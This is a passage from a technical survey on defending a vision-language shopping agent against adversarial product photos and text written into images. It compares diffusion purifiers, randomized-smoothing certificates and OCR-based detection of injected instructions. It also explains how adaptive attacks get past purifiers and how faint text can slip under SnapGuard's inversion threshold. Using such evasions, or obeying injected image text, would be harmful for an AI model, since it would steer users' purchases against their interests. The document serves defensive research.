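For ordinary photographs, the noise levels are 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 outside. The network first denoises only the masked area, as if filling a hole, while the filter keeps supplying the surroundings from the input, noised to the matching level. Once the level reaches 0.2, the network denoises the whole picture. In early trials, the filled area matched the surrounding texture but showed the wrong content. Pei and colleagues fixed this by adding back some noise at each step and denoising again.

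Sun and colleagues choose one level per image with a method called SSNI. It uses the score, which is the direction in which a small change would make the image more typical of the training pictures. The score tends to be longer for unusual images, and on small test images its length s grew with the perturbation budget. SSNI converts it to a noise level:

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(s − μ)/τ)).

Here t* is the level a fixed purifier would use, b is a small addition, μ is the average length on 5,000 clean images, and τ sets how sharply the level responds to s. An image with s = μ gets half of t* + b, and a very unusual image gets nearly the full t* + b. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, adding SSNI to DiffPure raised clean accuracy from 68.2% to 70.3% and accuracy against an adaptive attack at 4/255 from 30.3% to 33.7%.

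*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffCAP, a purifier for VLMs. DiffCAP adds noise to a picture in small increments and, after each one, computes the picture's embedding, the vector an image encoder produces to represent it. When two successive embeddings are similar enough, DiffCAP stops adding noise and denoises the picture. To set the threshold, Fu and colleagues add noise to pairs of clean and attacked images until both groups' embeddings change by similar amounts from one increment to the next.

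They also prove that adding enough noise returns an attacked image to its original class. But the proof assumes that the model favours the right class for clean images with noise added, at every noise level up to t = 1, where hardly any of the picture is left. Larger perturbations also require more noise, and the stopping rule doesn't measure the perturbation's size.

### Purifiers in front of an agent

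Lin and colleagues compared these purifiers on inputs to an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, using the shop pages and photographs containing text. Their diffusion model works on 256 × 256 pixel images, so they cut each input into overlapping tiles of that size (15 for the shop page), purified the tiles and blended them back together. They ran Divide-and-Conquer with its official 200 denoising steps and also made a four-step version. On the original papers' data, their copies of the purifiers matched the published accuracies within the margin of error, so faulty copies are unlikely to explain the results below.

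The four-step purifier lowered the score on text in clean images by 4.0 points with tiling and 35.7 points with shrinking, the official method. On 1,000 new questions, the drops were 5.9 and 41.5 points. The second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did worse. Its score fell by 58.8 points with shrinking, 32.3 more than with tiling, so the drop with tiling must have been about 26 points. A developer can't assume that a purifier that barely lowers one model's score will do the same with another model.

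On shop pages, the attacker didn't know about the filter and could change one product photo by up to 64/255. The table gives the share of pages on which the agent still chose correctly under the most damaging attack. Without a filter, the agent chose correctly on at most 28% of the first 60 pages.

| Filter | Clean cost (points) | Correct, 60 attacked pages | Correct, 273 new attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
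| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 83.2% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | 3.0 | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, page shrunk | 16.5 | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| DiffPure-style, fixed t = 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 79.5% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% | 39.2% |

When tested only against perturbations prepared to survive web compression, the four-step purifier kept the agent correct on 85.0% of pages. Among re-encoders that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did, the best kept it correct on 40.0%, a gap of 45 points (95% interval 31 to 56). With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and perturbations computed for that model, the purifier reached 78.3% and the re-encoder 28.3%.

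The purifier's advantage over re-encoding is smaller if the shop compresses its photos, as many do. After compression, the agent was correct on 90.8% of pages with the four-step purifier and 68.3% with the best comparable re-encoder. The gap was only 13 points on the second model. A developer should run this comparison on photos as the shop delivers them.

### Choosing a fixed noise level

Lin and colleagues also tested plain purification at several fixed levels. The second column shows the equivalent noise for each level on the 0 to 255 scale, again assuming the common schedule.

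| t | Noise relative to the picture (steps) | Clean cost (points) | Correct on attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 92 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 157 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 259 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the score by 3 points on clean pages and raises it by 33 on attacked ones. At 0.4, the agent does about as well on attacked pages as on clean ones, so most of its remaining mistakes probably come from the filter's damage rather than the attack. With only 60 attacked pages, the differences among 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are within the margin of error, but the jump from 0.1 to 0.2 is not.

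The best level depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share p of pages contains an attack and every wrong purchase is equally bad. Then moving from 0.1 to 0.2 pays off if

33.3 × p > 3.0 × (1 − p),

which means p above about 8%. Moving on from 0.2 to 0.3 pays off only above about 48%. If a purchase steered by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the thresholds fall to about 1% and 8%. These figures assume that attackers don't know about the filter.

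### Why estimating the noise failed

The mask in Divide-and-Conquer made little difference. Without it, the four-step purifier's accuracy on clean pages changed by a quarter of a point, and its accuracy on attacked pages fell by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 9.2. On the new pages it fell by 1.6 points, also within the margin of error. Extending the mask to the whole page, so that every part got the higher noise level, lowered accuracy on clean pages by another 8.5 points and did not improve it on attacked ones.

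SSNI performed worse than a fixed noise level. Plain purification at t = 0.175 reduced performance on clean pages by the same amount as SSNI, but kept the agent correct on 75.0% of attacked pages, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. SSNI had chosen an average level of only 0.048, and its estimate barely responded to the attack. On the tiles covering the seller's photo, the level was about 0.078 on clean pages and rose by only about 1% when the photo carried a coarse perturbation. Such perturbations consist of smooth changes in brightness and colour, which are common in ordinary photos, so the estimator didn't register them as unusual.

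DiffCAP stopped adding noise too early. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of its stopping rule, with different encoders and thresholds, and none kept the agent correct on more than 35% of attacked pages. The rule stops when the embeddings from two successive rounds of noise are nearly the same. That can happen because the noise has masked the perturbation, or because the perturbation is strong enough to survive both rounds, and the rule can't distinguish these cases.

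Estimating the noise level for each image worked better on small perturbations. On photographs with text and a budget of 8/255, the model scored 22.8% without a filter, 60.6% with DiffCAP, 84.7% with SSNI and 87.6% with the four-step purifier. SSNI was originally tested on perturbations of this size. A seller who doesn't mind people noticing can use larger and smoother perturbations, and then a developer is better off fixing the noise level in advance.

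### Attackers who know about the purifier

Lin and colleagues then let the attacker compute the perturbation through each filter, on the exact page where the photo would appear. The table includes a stronger setting of the four-step purifier, with a noise level of 0.3 instead of 0.2 outside the mask. This setting lowers performance on clean inputs by 5.3 points.

| Filter | Pages | Correct, attacker unaware of filter | Correct, adaptive attacker |
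|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step purifier | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Four-step purifier, stronger setting | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed t = 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The stronger setting hardly helped against the unaware attacker but gained 23 points against the adaptive one. A developer who tunes the noise level only against unaware attackers would probably set it too low.

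Like all adaptive results, the purifier figures are upper bounds, and they are probably looser than the figure for JPEG. The attack has to trace the gradient back through every denoising step on every tile that covers the photo, and the noise is different each time, so the search can miss attacks that would work. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack for longer, the fixed-level purifier lost another 15 points and the four-step purifier lost only 2.5. The smaller drop is weak reassurance, because the four-step purifier's accuracy started at 97.5% in that check, compared with 57.5% in the main test. The check must therefore have used easier pages or a weaker version of the attack. They didn't run it on the stronger setting, so the 80.8% is the least tested of the main results.

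Earlier diffusion purifiers have a poor record. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of existing attacks on them to randomness, heavy memory use and gradients that vanish or explode over many steps. Some testers instead used BPDA on the whole purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities* shows that this works for JPEG because JPEG barely changes a clean picture, but fails for diffusion purifiers because they substantially change even clean pictures. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.9% against BPDA and 48.0% against an attack with better gradients.

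In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in the gradient code of all the earlier tests they examined. In one case, rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different noise levels from the forward one. They corrected these mistakes and changed how success is counted. Earlier tests typically purified the finished attack image once, which left the result partly to luck. Kassis and colleagues purified it ten times and took a majority vote. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure then kept 72.3% accuracy against BPDA and 39.5% against the exact gradient. If one mistake in ten runs counted as a successful attack, accuracy was 17.2%. That stricter count suits an attacker who can retry until one attempt works, but the average success rate matters more for a seller whose photo reaches thousands of shoppers' agents.

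Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack works because the denoising network can itself be attacked. Purifiers are supposed to pull every input back towards natural pictures, but the network that does this is only an approximation, and the right input can steer it towards a picture the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes what the attack optimises but doesn't guarantee success, so the evidence that the attack works comes mostly from measurements.

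They also designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. It has no limit per pixel, but a measure of visual similarity keeps the picture looking the same. Noise hides smooth changes poorly because it averages out over an area. At t = 0.2, the noise averaged over a 32 × 32 pixel patch has a standard deviation of only about 3 brightness steps. Even when the purifiers used majority voting, this attack reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and a second purifier to between 0% and 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *TARO* (2026) also measured 0.0% for two standard purifiers on CIFAR-10, though it reports that its own design was much more robust.

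These tests again let the attacker alter the entire image, not just one photo on a page. Lin and colleagues included a coarse perturbation in their adaptive attack but didn't try the one from *DiffBreak*. Until someone tries it, 57.5% and 80.8% are best read as upper limits on what a shop could expect.

An attacker may not need access to the agent's model. *PureProof* (2026) computes perturbations on other models and uses the attacker's own diffusion model to make them survive purification. It aims to make a VLM describe a picture as something else. In one example, GPT-5 described a photo of a chameleon on a leaf as a bathroom sink area, even after DiffPure at t = 0.15. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the similarity between the model's description and the attacker's target was 0.45 after DiffPure, compared with 0.36 for an adapted version of the *DiffBreak* method. These scores don't measure how often the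 attack succeeds, and the GPT-5 cases are selected examples. Causing a wrong description is also easier than causing a particular click or tool call.

### Time

One run of the four-step purifier on a shop page took 1.05 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, and one run of the 200-step version took 45.57 seconds. SSNI took 12.35 seconds and DiffCAP took 0.57. The losses on clean inputs reported above depend on combining several runs, which multiplies these times unless the runs happen in parallel. Both versions of Divide-and-Conquer averaged four runs per shop page, which takes about 4 seconds with four steps and 3 minutes with 200. For a task with 20 screenshots, that adds up to 84 seconds with four steps and about an hour with 200.

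Reading text takes longer. At 1.41 seconds per run, the 20-run vote behind the 4.0-point clean cost takes 28 seconds per photograph.

An agent that stores pictures can purify each one once, when it arrives. In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) tested this on a simulated shopping assistant that remembers users' photos and uses them for later recommendations. Altered photos in its memory steered those recommendations in 82.3% of cases without a defence and 45.2% with DiffPure, which added 0.3 seconds per upload. But storing one purified copy loses much of the benefit of randomness. If that copy still carries the attack, the agent will be exposed to it every time it uses the picture.

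### What the shop results leave open

Lin and colleagues' agent made only one decision per page, choosing one of five product numbers. It didn't scroll, compare pages or recover from mistakes, so the results don't show whether errors would build up or get corrected in a longer task. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and purifying clean inputs reduced their performance on text by different amounts, so it's risky to extend the results to larger models.

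The shop's product photos may also have been easier to purify than other images, because they came from ImageNet, the dataset on which the diffusion model was trained. Purification could do more damage to images of packaging and labels, and to screenshots of software.

None of the attacks used written instructions. Such instructions would probably survive purification, just as they survive re-encoding, and the diffusion model may even sharpen faint letters as it removes the noise around them.

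## Randomized smoothing and its certificates

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof that it works, which nobody has for a purifier. The method takes the majority answer over many noisy copies of the input, and a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter that answer. The guarantee holds against any attack within that distance, even if the attacker knows the filter. For a page the size of our shop's, though, the distance is very short.

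### From a vote to a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of the theorem that most later work builds on. Suppose the agent has to pick one of the five product cards. The filter adds a random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and asks the agent to choose. It repeats this many times with fresh noise. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy produces the most common answer. If p is above ½, the majority answer stays the same for every change to the page with an ℓ2 size below

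R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A normally distributed value has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. The radius therefore grows with the amount of noise and with the share of noisy copies that get the same label.

The proof looks for the worst model that fits the votes. The noisy copies of the clean page form a round cloud, and an attack δ moves the whole cloud by a distance ‖δ‖. The votes reveal only that the model gives the original answer on a share p of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that the move costs the most votes when the model's boundary between two answers is flat and at right angles to the direction of the attack. On the shifted cloud, such a model still gives the original answer with probability

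Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. Take σ = 0.25 and p = 99%. An attack of length 0.25 lowers the original answer's share to 91% at worst, and one of length 0.5 lowers it to 63%. At a length of 0.58 the share reaches 50% and the majority can tip. Every other model does at least as well as this one, so the guarantee holds for all of them. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't support a larger radius.

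The theorem assumes nothing else about the model, so a developer can put a denoiser between the noise and the model, much as a purifier does, and treat the denoiser and model as a single model. Cohen and colleagues instead trained their classifier on noisy pictures, because a network trained only on clean pictures may not recognise anything in noisy ones.

The guarantee also applies around the altered page, which is the only version the filter receives. If the radius around that page is larger than the seller's change, the original page would have produced the same answer. Researchers call the answer and its radius a certificate. It guarantees that the answer is stable within that radius, but the answer can still be wrong.

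### How many copies it takes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the filter has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the most common answer, then counted how often that answer came up in 100,000 new copies. They used this count to calculate a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and put it into the formula. If all n copies agree, the bound is 0.001 to the power of 1/n. The table gives the resulting radius for σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

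| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Radius R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81 | 0.95 |

A thousand times as many copies gives only 2.5 times the radius. If just 1% of the 100,000 copies give a different answer, the radius falls from 0.95 to about 0.57.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, with a network far smaller than a VLM. Finding the majority answer without a certified radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. To keep the chance of a wrong majority low, their method gives no answer when the vote is too close. This happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can therefore stop the agent by pushing the vote towards a tie, without changing the majority answer.

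The noise also makes the model less accurate. The table shows the best results Cohen and colleagues got on ImageNet at each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs the classifier got right with a certificate of at least that radius. The last column shows the size of the change, in steps on the scale from 0 to 255, when the radius is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel picture.

| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on clean photographs | Certified accuracy | Change allowed to every value |
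|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 steps |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 steps |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 steps |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 steps |

### The guarantee on the shop page

An attack that changes all 1,555,200 values on the shop page by the usual 8 steps has an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √1,555,200, or about 39. With 100,000 unanimous copies, a guarantee that covers this attack would need σ = 39/3.81, or about 10. The noise would then have a standard deviation ten times the range from black to white, and no agent could read the page through it. At σ = 0.25, the radius of 0.95 spread evenly over the page allows each value to change by only about 0.2 steps. Pixel values are whole numbers, so changing every value by even one step would fall outside the guarantee.

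Our seller controls only one photo, so the filter has a smaller change to cover. An 8-step change to that photo has an ℓ2 size of about 9.6, and covering it requires σ of about 2.5. At σ = 0.25, the guarantee allows about 0.8 steps per value of the photo. If the filter can tell where the photos are, it can add noise only to them and leave the prices readable, because the theorem still holds for changes inside the noisy area. But σ = 2.5 would destroy the photos, which the agent needs to make its choice.

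Cohen and colleagues argue that images with more pixels can tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of the noise while the object stays recognisable. Averaging blocks of 20 × 20 pixels would reduce noise of σ = 10 to 0.5, which their classifier could partly cope with. But it would also shrink the shop page to 48 × 27 pixels and each product photo to about 9 × 9. The argument works for images with more pixels than the task needs, but an agent's screenshot is full of small print and small photos.

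### Changing the noise

Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so it protects a round region, which is the shape an ℓ2 limit describes. An ℓ∞ limit describes a cube, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that some other noise would suit it. Two papers in 2020 showed that, in general, no type of noise avoids the problem with large inputs.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered noise of any distribution. They required it to protect every possible model against every change of up to ε per value, whenever the top answer leads the runner-up by more than a share m of the votes. They proved that the variance of the noise, averaged over the d values of the image, must then be at least

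(ε² × d / 800) × (1 − m) / m².

The required standard deviation therefore grows with √d. For the shop page, with ε = 8/255 and a lead of half the votes, it is at least 2, twice the full range of pixel values. Normal noise would need a standard deviation of about 58 for the same guarantee. The two figures differ by a large constant factor, but both grow with √d, and Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is almost optimal for ℓ∞.

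Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, made stronger assumptions and got a tighter limit. The noise on each value must be independent, with the same symmetric and continuous distribution of standard deviation σ. If the top two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, with p₁ at least ½, the largest ℓ∞ radius that anyone can certify is at most

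σ / (2√2 × √d) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, this limit is 0.36 steps per value on the shop page. Normal noise achieves 0.12 steps, so a replacement of this kind could at most triple that. Kumar and colleagues showed that normal noise is within a constant factor of the best in a family of distributions that includes normal and Laplace noise. Uniform noise does far worse, with a limit that shrinks as 1/d.

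The proof uses a model much like the weighted sum that a seller could attack by nudging every pixel. Suppose a model adds up all the values on the page and decides based on the total. Raising each value by 8/255 raises the total by about 48,800. Noise with σ = 0.25 mostly cancels out in the sum and moves the total by only about 312. The attack's shift is about 156 times larger than the noise's, so a vote over noisy copies cannot hide it.

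These theorems limit what a developer can prove from the vote shares alone, without assuming anything about the model. They don't show that an attack on a real smoothed agent would succeed, and a developer who knows more about the model can prove more.

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measured the vote under a second noise distribution, restricted to shorter noise. If the model is always right when the noise is below a certain length, and the image is large enough, they can certify an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d with a suitable choice of noise. The ℓ2 length of an attack that changes every value by a fixed amount also grows with √d, so the guarantee per value doesn't shrink as images get larger. At σ = 0.25 it is at least 1.3 steps per value, compared with 0.2 for ordinary smoothing of the shop page. Reaching 8 steps by this formula still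 requires σ of about 1.6. The condition that the model always be right below a certain noise length is also demanding, though Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy it for a significant portion of photographs.

Splitting the image is another way to reduce the number of values. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divided each picture into two interleaved half-pictures, ran a separate classifier on noisy copies of each, and added up the votes. The radius is

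R = σ/√2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_left) + Φ⁻¹(p_right)).

If the result for each half is as firm as it would have been for the whole picture, the radius is √2 times the ordinary one, or about 0.28 steps per value on the shop page instead of 0.2. Xia, Yu and colleagues prove that their upper limit on the radius falls more slowly as images grow, at a rate of 1/√m + 1/√n for halves of m and n values. But with equal halves this rate is still proportional to 1/√d, so the gain is a constant factor. Each half is also missing every other pixel of the small print.

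### Certificates for generated text

Randomized smoothing takes a vote among a model's answers to noisy copies of an input, which works only if the answers can match. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model (VLM) writes sentences, so 1,000 noisy copies might produce 1,000 different wordings with one vote each. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests three ways to get answers that can be counted together. A second model can label each answer as harmful or harmless. The system can restrict the VLM to a fixed set of actions, such as a robot's commands to move forward or open its gripper. Or a second model can compare each new answer with the earlier ones and count it with any that mean the same.

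The shopping agent must return one of five product numbers, so smoothing can certify its choice directly. An agent that clicks on pixel coordinates would need an extra step that converts each click into the item it lands on, because two noisy copies of the input will rarely produce exactly the same point.

The second model can make mistakes. Suppose there are only two kinds of answer and the second model swaps them with probability e, which is below ½. If a share q of the answers receives the winning label, the true share is

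p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With q = 90% and e = 5%, p is 94.4%. When q is above ½, random swaps make the vote look closer than it is, so a developer who doesn't know e can safely use q in place of p. This assumes the errors are random. If a certain wording reliably makes the second model mislabel answers, an attacker could try to produce that wording, and the certificate would then cover the label but not the answer's actual meaning.

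Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, an open-weight VLM, with Gemma 2 as the second model and σ = 0.5. They used an earlier attack that alters an image to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For requests the model usually refused even with noise, they certified that no change to the image within the radius could make most of its answers harmful. One of the four requests they show in detail got no certificate because the model mostly complied. The average radius was similar to those for image classifiers, so on a large screenshot it would also allow very little change per value.

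Their main advance is in the number of copies. They derived an approximate rule for the share of the ideal radius that n copies retain:

1 − 1.64 × z/√n,

where z is 3.29 at their confidence level of 99.9%. The rule assumes that for nearly all inputs the top answer has a probability of at least 70%. It gives 46% of the ideal radius for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000. In the tests, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000 and about 60% of the radius of 1,000. On four A100 data-centre chips, a certificate took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. If an agent's screenshots took as long, a task with 20 of them would need about a minute or about 13 minutes.

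A different approach certifies the vision encoder and leaves the text alone. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the encoder's features over noisy copies of the picture. They then guarantee a minimum cosine similarity between the averaged features of an attacked picture and the original features of the clean one. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity stays at or above 0.5 for every change with an ℓ2 size up to

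R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(S) − 0.674),

where S measures how well the features survive noise, from 0 to 1. If noisy features have an average similarity of 0.9 to the clean ones, S is 0.95, and σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.24. For tasks that depend only on cosine similarity, such as matching pictures to captions, this can yield a guarantee about the final answer. For a VLM that writes text, Xia, Ding and colleagues report better results under attack, but the proof stops at the features, and similar features could still lead to a different click. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey from 2026, likewise finds that certificates suit single perception components, while the survey calls it challenging to certify text generation and instruction-following from end to end.

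### Attacks on the image and the text together

A seller can alter a product's photo and its description at once. Separate certificates for the photo and the text don't cover this, even if each change stays within its certificate's limit. Suppose the right answer has 90% of the votes, and the worst permitted change to either the photo or the text alone lowers that to 60%. Making both changes may lower it below 50%.

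In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a joint certificate for changes to an image and its accompanying text. Their filter adds normal noise to the image and randomly replaces some of the text's tokens. For each noisy pair of image and text, they calculate how much more likely the pair is with the attack than without it. They then assume that the model fails on the pairs whose likelihood the attack increases by the largest factor, until these failures account for all the votes the model lost on the clean input. This gives a worst case for both changes at once, which a computer can find by solving an equation with one unknown.

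The method was tested on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The test used internet memes whose picture and text are each harmless but together form a hateful message, and the attacker tried to make the model label them safe. On 100 examples where at least one method gave a certificate, the average certified image radius was 3.99 for the image alone and 3.76 if the attacker could also append one token. The certificate covered an average of about 3 appended tokens. It covered almost nothing with five or more, so even a short injected sentence would be too long. When the attacker could replace any token in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens.

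The radii are large because of an unusual voting rule. The filter labels a meme unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about 1 in 22,000) look unsafe. This low threshold adds 3.9σ to the radius compared with a majority vote. The rule suits a safety filter when false alarms are preferable to misses, although a harmless post then passes only if almost all of its noisy copies look safe. The shopping agent can't use the rule because it must choose one of five products, any of which could be the answer.

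The default method took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, using 10,000 copies of each input. Delattre and colleagues also describe a faster version that takes 44 seconds but certifies smaller changes.

### Smoothing without a useful certificate

Some filters use a majority vote, as randomized smoothing does, but come without its guarantee. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called SmoothVLM for adversarial patches, where the attacker can change the pixels in one small area by any amount. It makes several copies of the picture, blacks out random pixels in each, and runs the model on each copy. It then checks whether most of the answers carry the attacker's message, and returns an answer from the majority. With 10 copies, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, a VLM from 2023.

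SmoothVLM's formula for its success rate assumes that blacking out enough of the patch usually breaks the attack. If masking breaks the attack in 80% of copies, a vote over 10 copies succeeds about 99% of the time. If a better attack lowers the 80% to 40%, the vote succeeds only 37% of the time. Sun, Wang and colleagues tried an attack that accounted for the random masking, and it failed. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of the search, which doesn't prove that no patch can withstand the masking. They also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image.

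They describe their method as 10,000 times more efficient than that of Cohen and colleagues, which uses 100,000 copies. It can use fewer copies because the two methods provide different guarantees. Under Cohen and colleagues' theorem, 10 unanimous copies show with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 50.1%, so the radius is practically zero.

Other filters add noise after the model has turned its input into vectors. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes a version for text. The model continues several noisy copies of the prompt in parallel and picks each new token by a vote across the copies before moving on to the next. To save time, it can use the vote for only the first part of the answer, then finish from the prompt without noise. *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends this to VLMs and tests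 it against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output from the model. The noise lowered the attack success rate, particularly when it pointed along each token's original vector instead of in a random direction. This result was measured on a fixed set of attacks and does not provide a certified radius. It is also little evidence of whether the noise would stop our seller, whose photo leads the agent to make an ordinary-looking purchase.

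### Why no certificate covers a written line

Suppose the seller writes a line of text on a white part of the photo, turning 2,000 pixels black. With three values per pixel, each changing by the full range of 1, the ℓ2 size of the change is √(2,000 × 3), or about 77. That is about 80 times the radius of 0.95 that 100,000 unanimous copies give at σ = 0.25, and a radius that large would need a σ of about 20. Even turning one white pixel black is a change of √3, or about 1.7, which is outside the radius. Faint writing can also fall outside it. If the same letters differ from their background by only 8 steps, the size of the change is still 2.4.

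A radius large enough to cover any line of text would create a new problem, because a price is also a few dark characters on a light background. The certificate would guarantee that the agent makes the same choice whatever the line contains, so the agent couldn't respond to a changed price.

The vote can even favour the seller. If the written instruction is large enough to read through the noise and the model follows it, the model will name the seller's product for nearly all the copies, and the filter will certify that choice as stable.

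## Finding and removing written instructions in an image

Written instructions that the agent can read tend to survive compression, purification and voting, so a filter has to target the words themselves. It can read and check them, cover them, replace the image with a description, or make the model worse at reading. This is difficult because the image may also contain words the agent needs, such as button labels, prices and delivery addresses.

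### Reading the words and checking them

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the words in a picture into ordinary text, usually with the position of each word. A text filter can then search that text for injections, with all the usual weaknesses of text filters. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five text detectors on words that an OCR model had extracted from attacked web images. Averaged over the eight types of attack, the detectors caught between 0% and 29%. Three of the types were perturbations, which need no words. Without those three, the best detector's average rises to 46%, but it still missed every malicious pop-up. The OCR model also took 79 seconds per screenshot, or about 26 minutes for a task with 20 screenshots.

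SnapGuard itself uses a simpler OCR program and takes 1.8 seconds. To catch faint writing, it reads each screenshot twice, the second time after inverting every pixel brighter than 240. Suppose faint letters have a brightness of 235 on a white background of 255. Inverting turns the background black and leaves the letters unchanged, so the difference in brightness grows from 20 to 235. But if the letters have a brightness of 245, they are inverted too, and the difference stays at 10. An attacker who knows the threshold can therefore avoid the increase in contrast by making the letters slightly brighter than 240.

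The filter then searches both readings for cues such as invitations to click, requests for passwords and attempts to override the user. This search and a check for unusually plain pages together caught 66% of attacks, or 57% without the second reading. They also raised false alarms on 14% of harmless screenshots. If false alarms were independent, 95% of tasks with 20 harmless screenshots would have at least one. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to SnapGuard usually get past it.

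Some systems give the agent the extracted text in place of the picture, which can make it more likely to obey commands hidden there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave models documents containing commands that asked for small changes to the answer, such as an added marker. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 1.1% of the time when it saw the documents as page images and 41.8% when it got OCR transcripts of the same pages. Fixing the OCR errors in the commands made little difference. *Render Before Reading* relies on the same effect, turning the text of every tool output into an image because the agent's software generally can't tell which outputs an attacker controls.

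Page images are not safe in general, though. Qwen obeyed 78% of the commands in images that told it to replace its whole answer with a fixed phrase. Still, a developer who uses a model like this one would do better to check the transcript, then discard it and give the model the image. An agent that gets only the transcript also loses the product photos, and it can click on a button only if the OCR program passes on the button's position.

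### Covering and repainting

A filter can also keep the picture and remove only the suspicious words. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) proposes a typical pipeline that reads the text, checks the file's metadata, gives each patch of the picture a trust score, and blurs or blacks out patches with a low score. The pipeline also limits the model's attention to untrusted content.

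That last step may do little for images. Liu, Xu and colleagues blocked Qwen's language model from attending to the tokens that covered a command. This cut the attack success rate to zero when the command was in text, but when it was in a page image, the rate fell only from 53% to 47% for one type of command and from 79% to 76% for another. The vision encoder mixes information across the whole page, so the other visual tokens also carried the command. When the researchers also replaced those tokens' features with features from a clean page, the attack stopped working. A filter therefore has to paint over the command's pixels before the encoder runs.

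Covering the words in a seller's photo of a coffee packet removes any injection the filter finds, but it also removes the brand, the size and the word "decaf". If the filter works on the finished screenshot, it may also cover prices and button labels.

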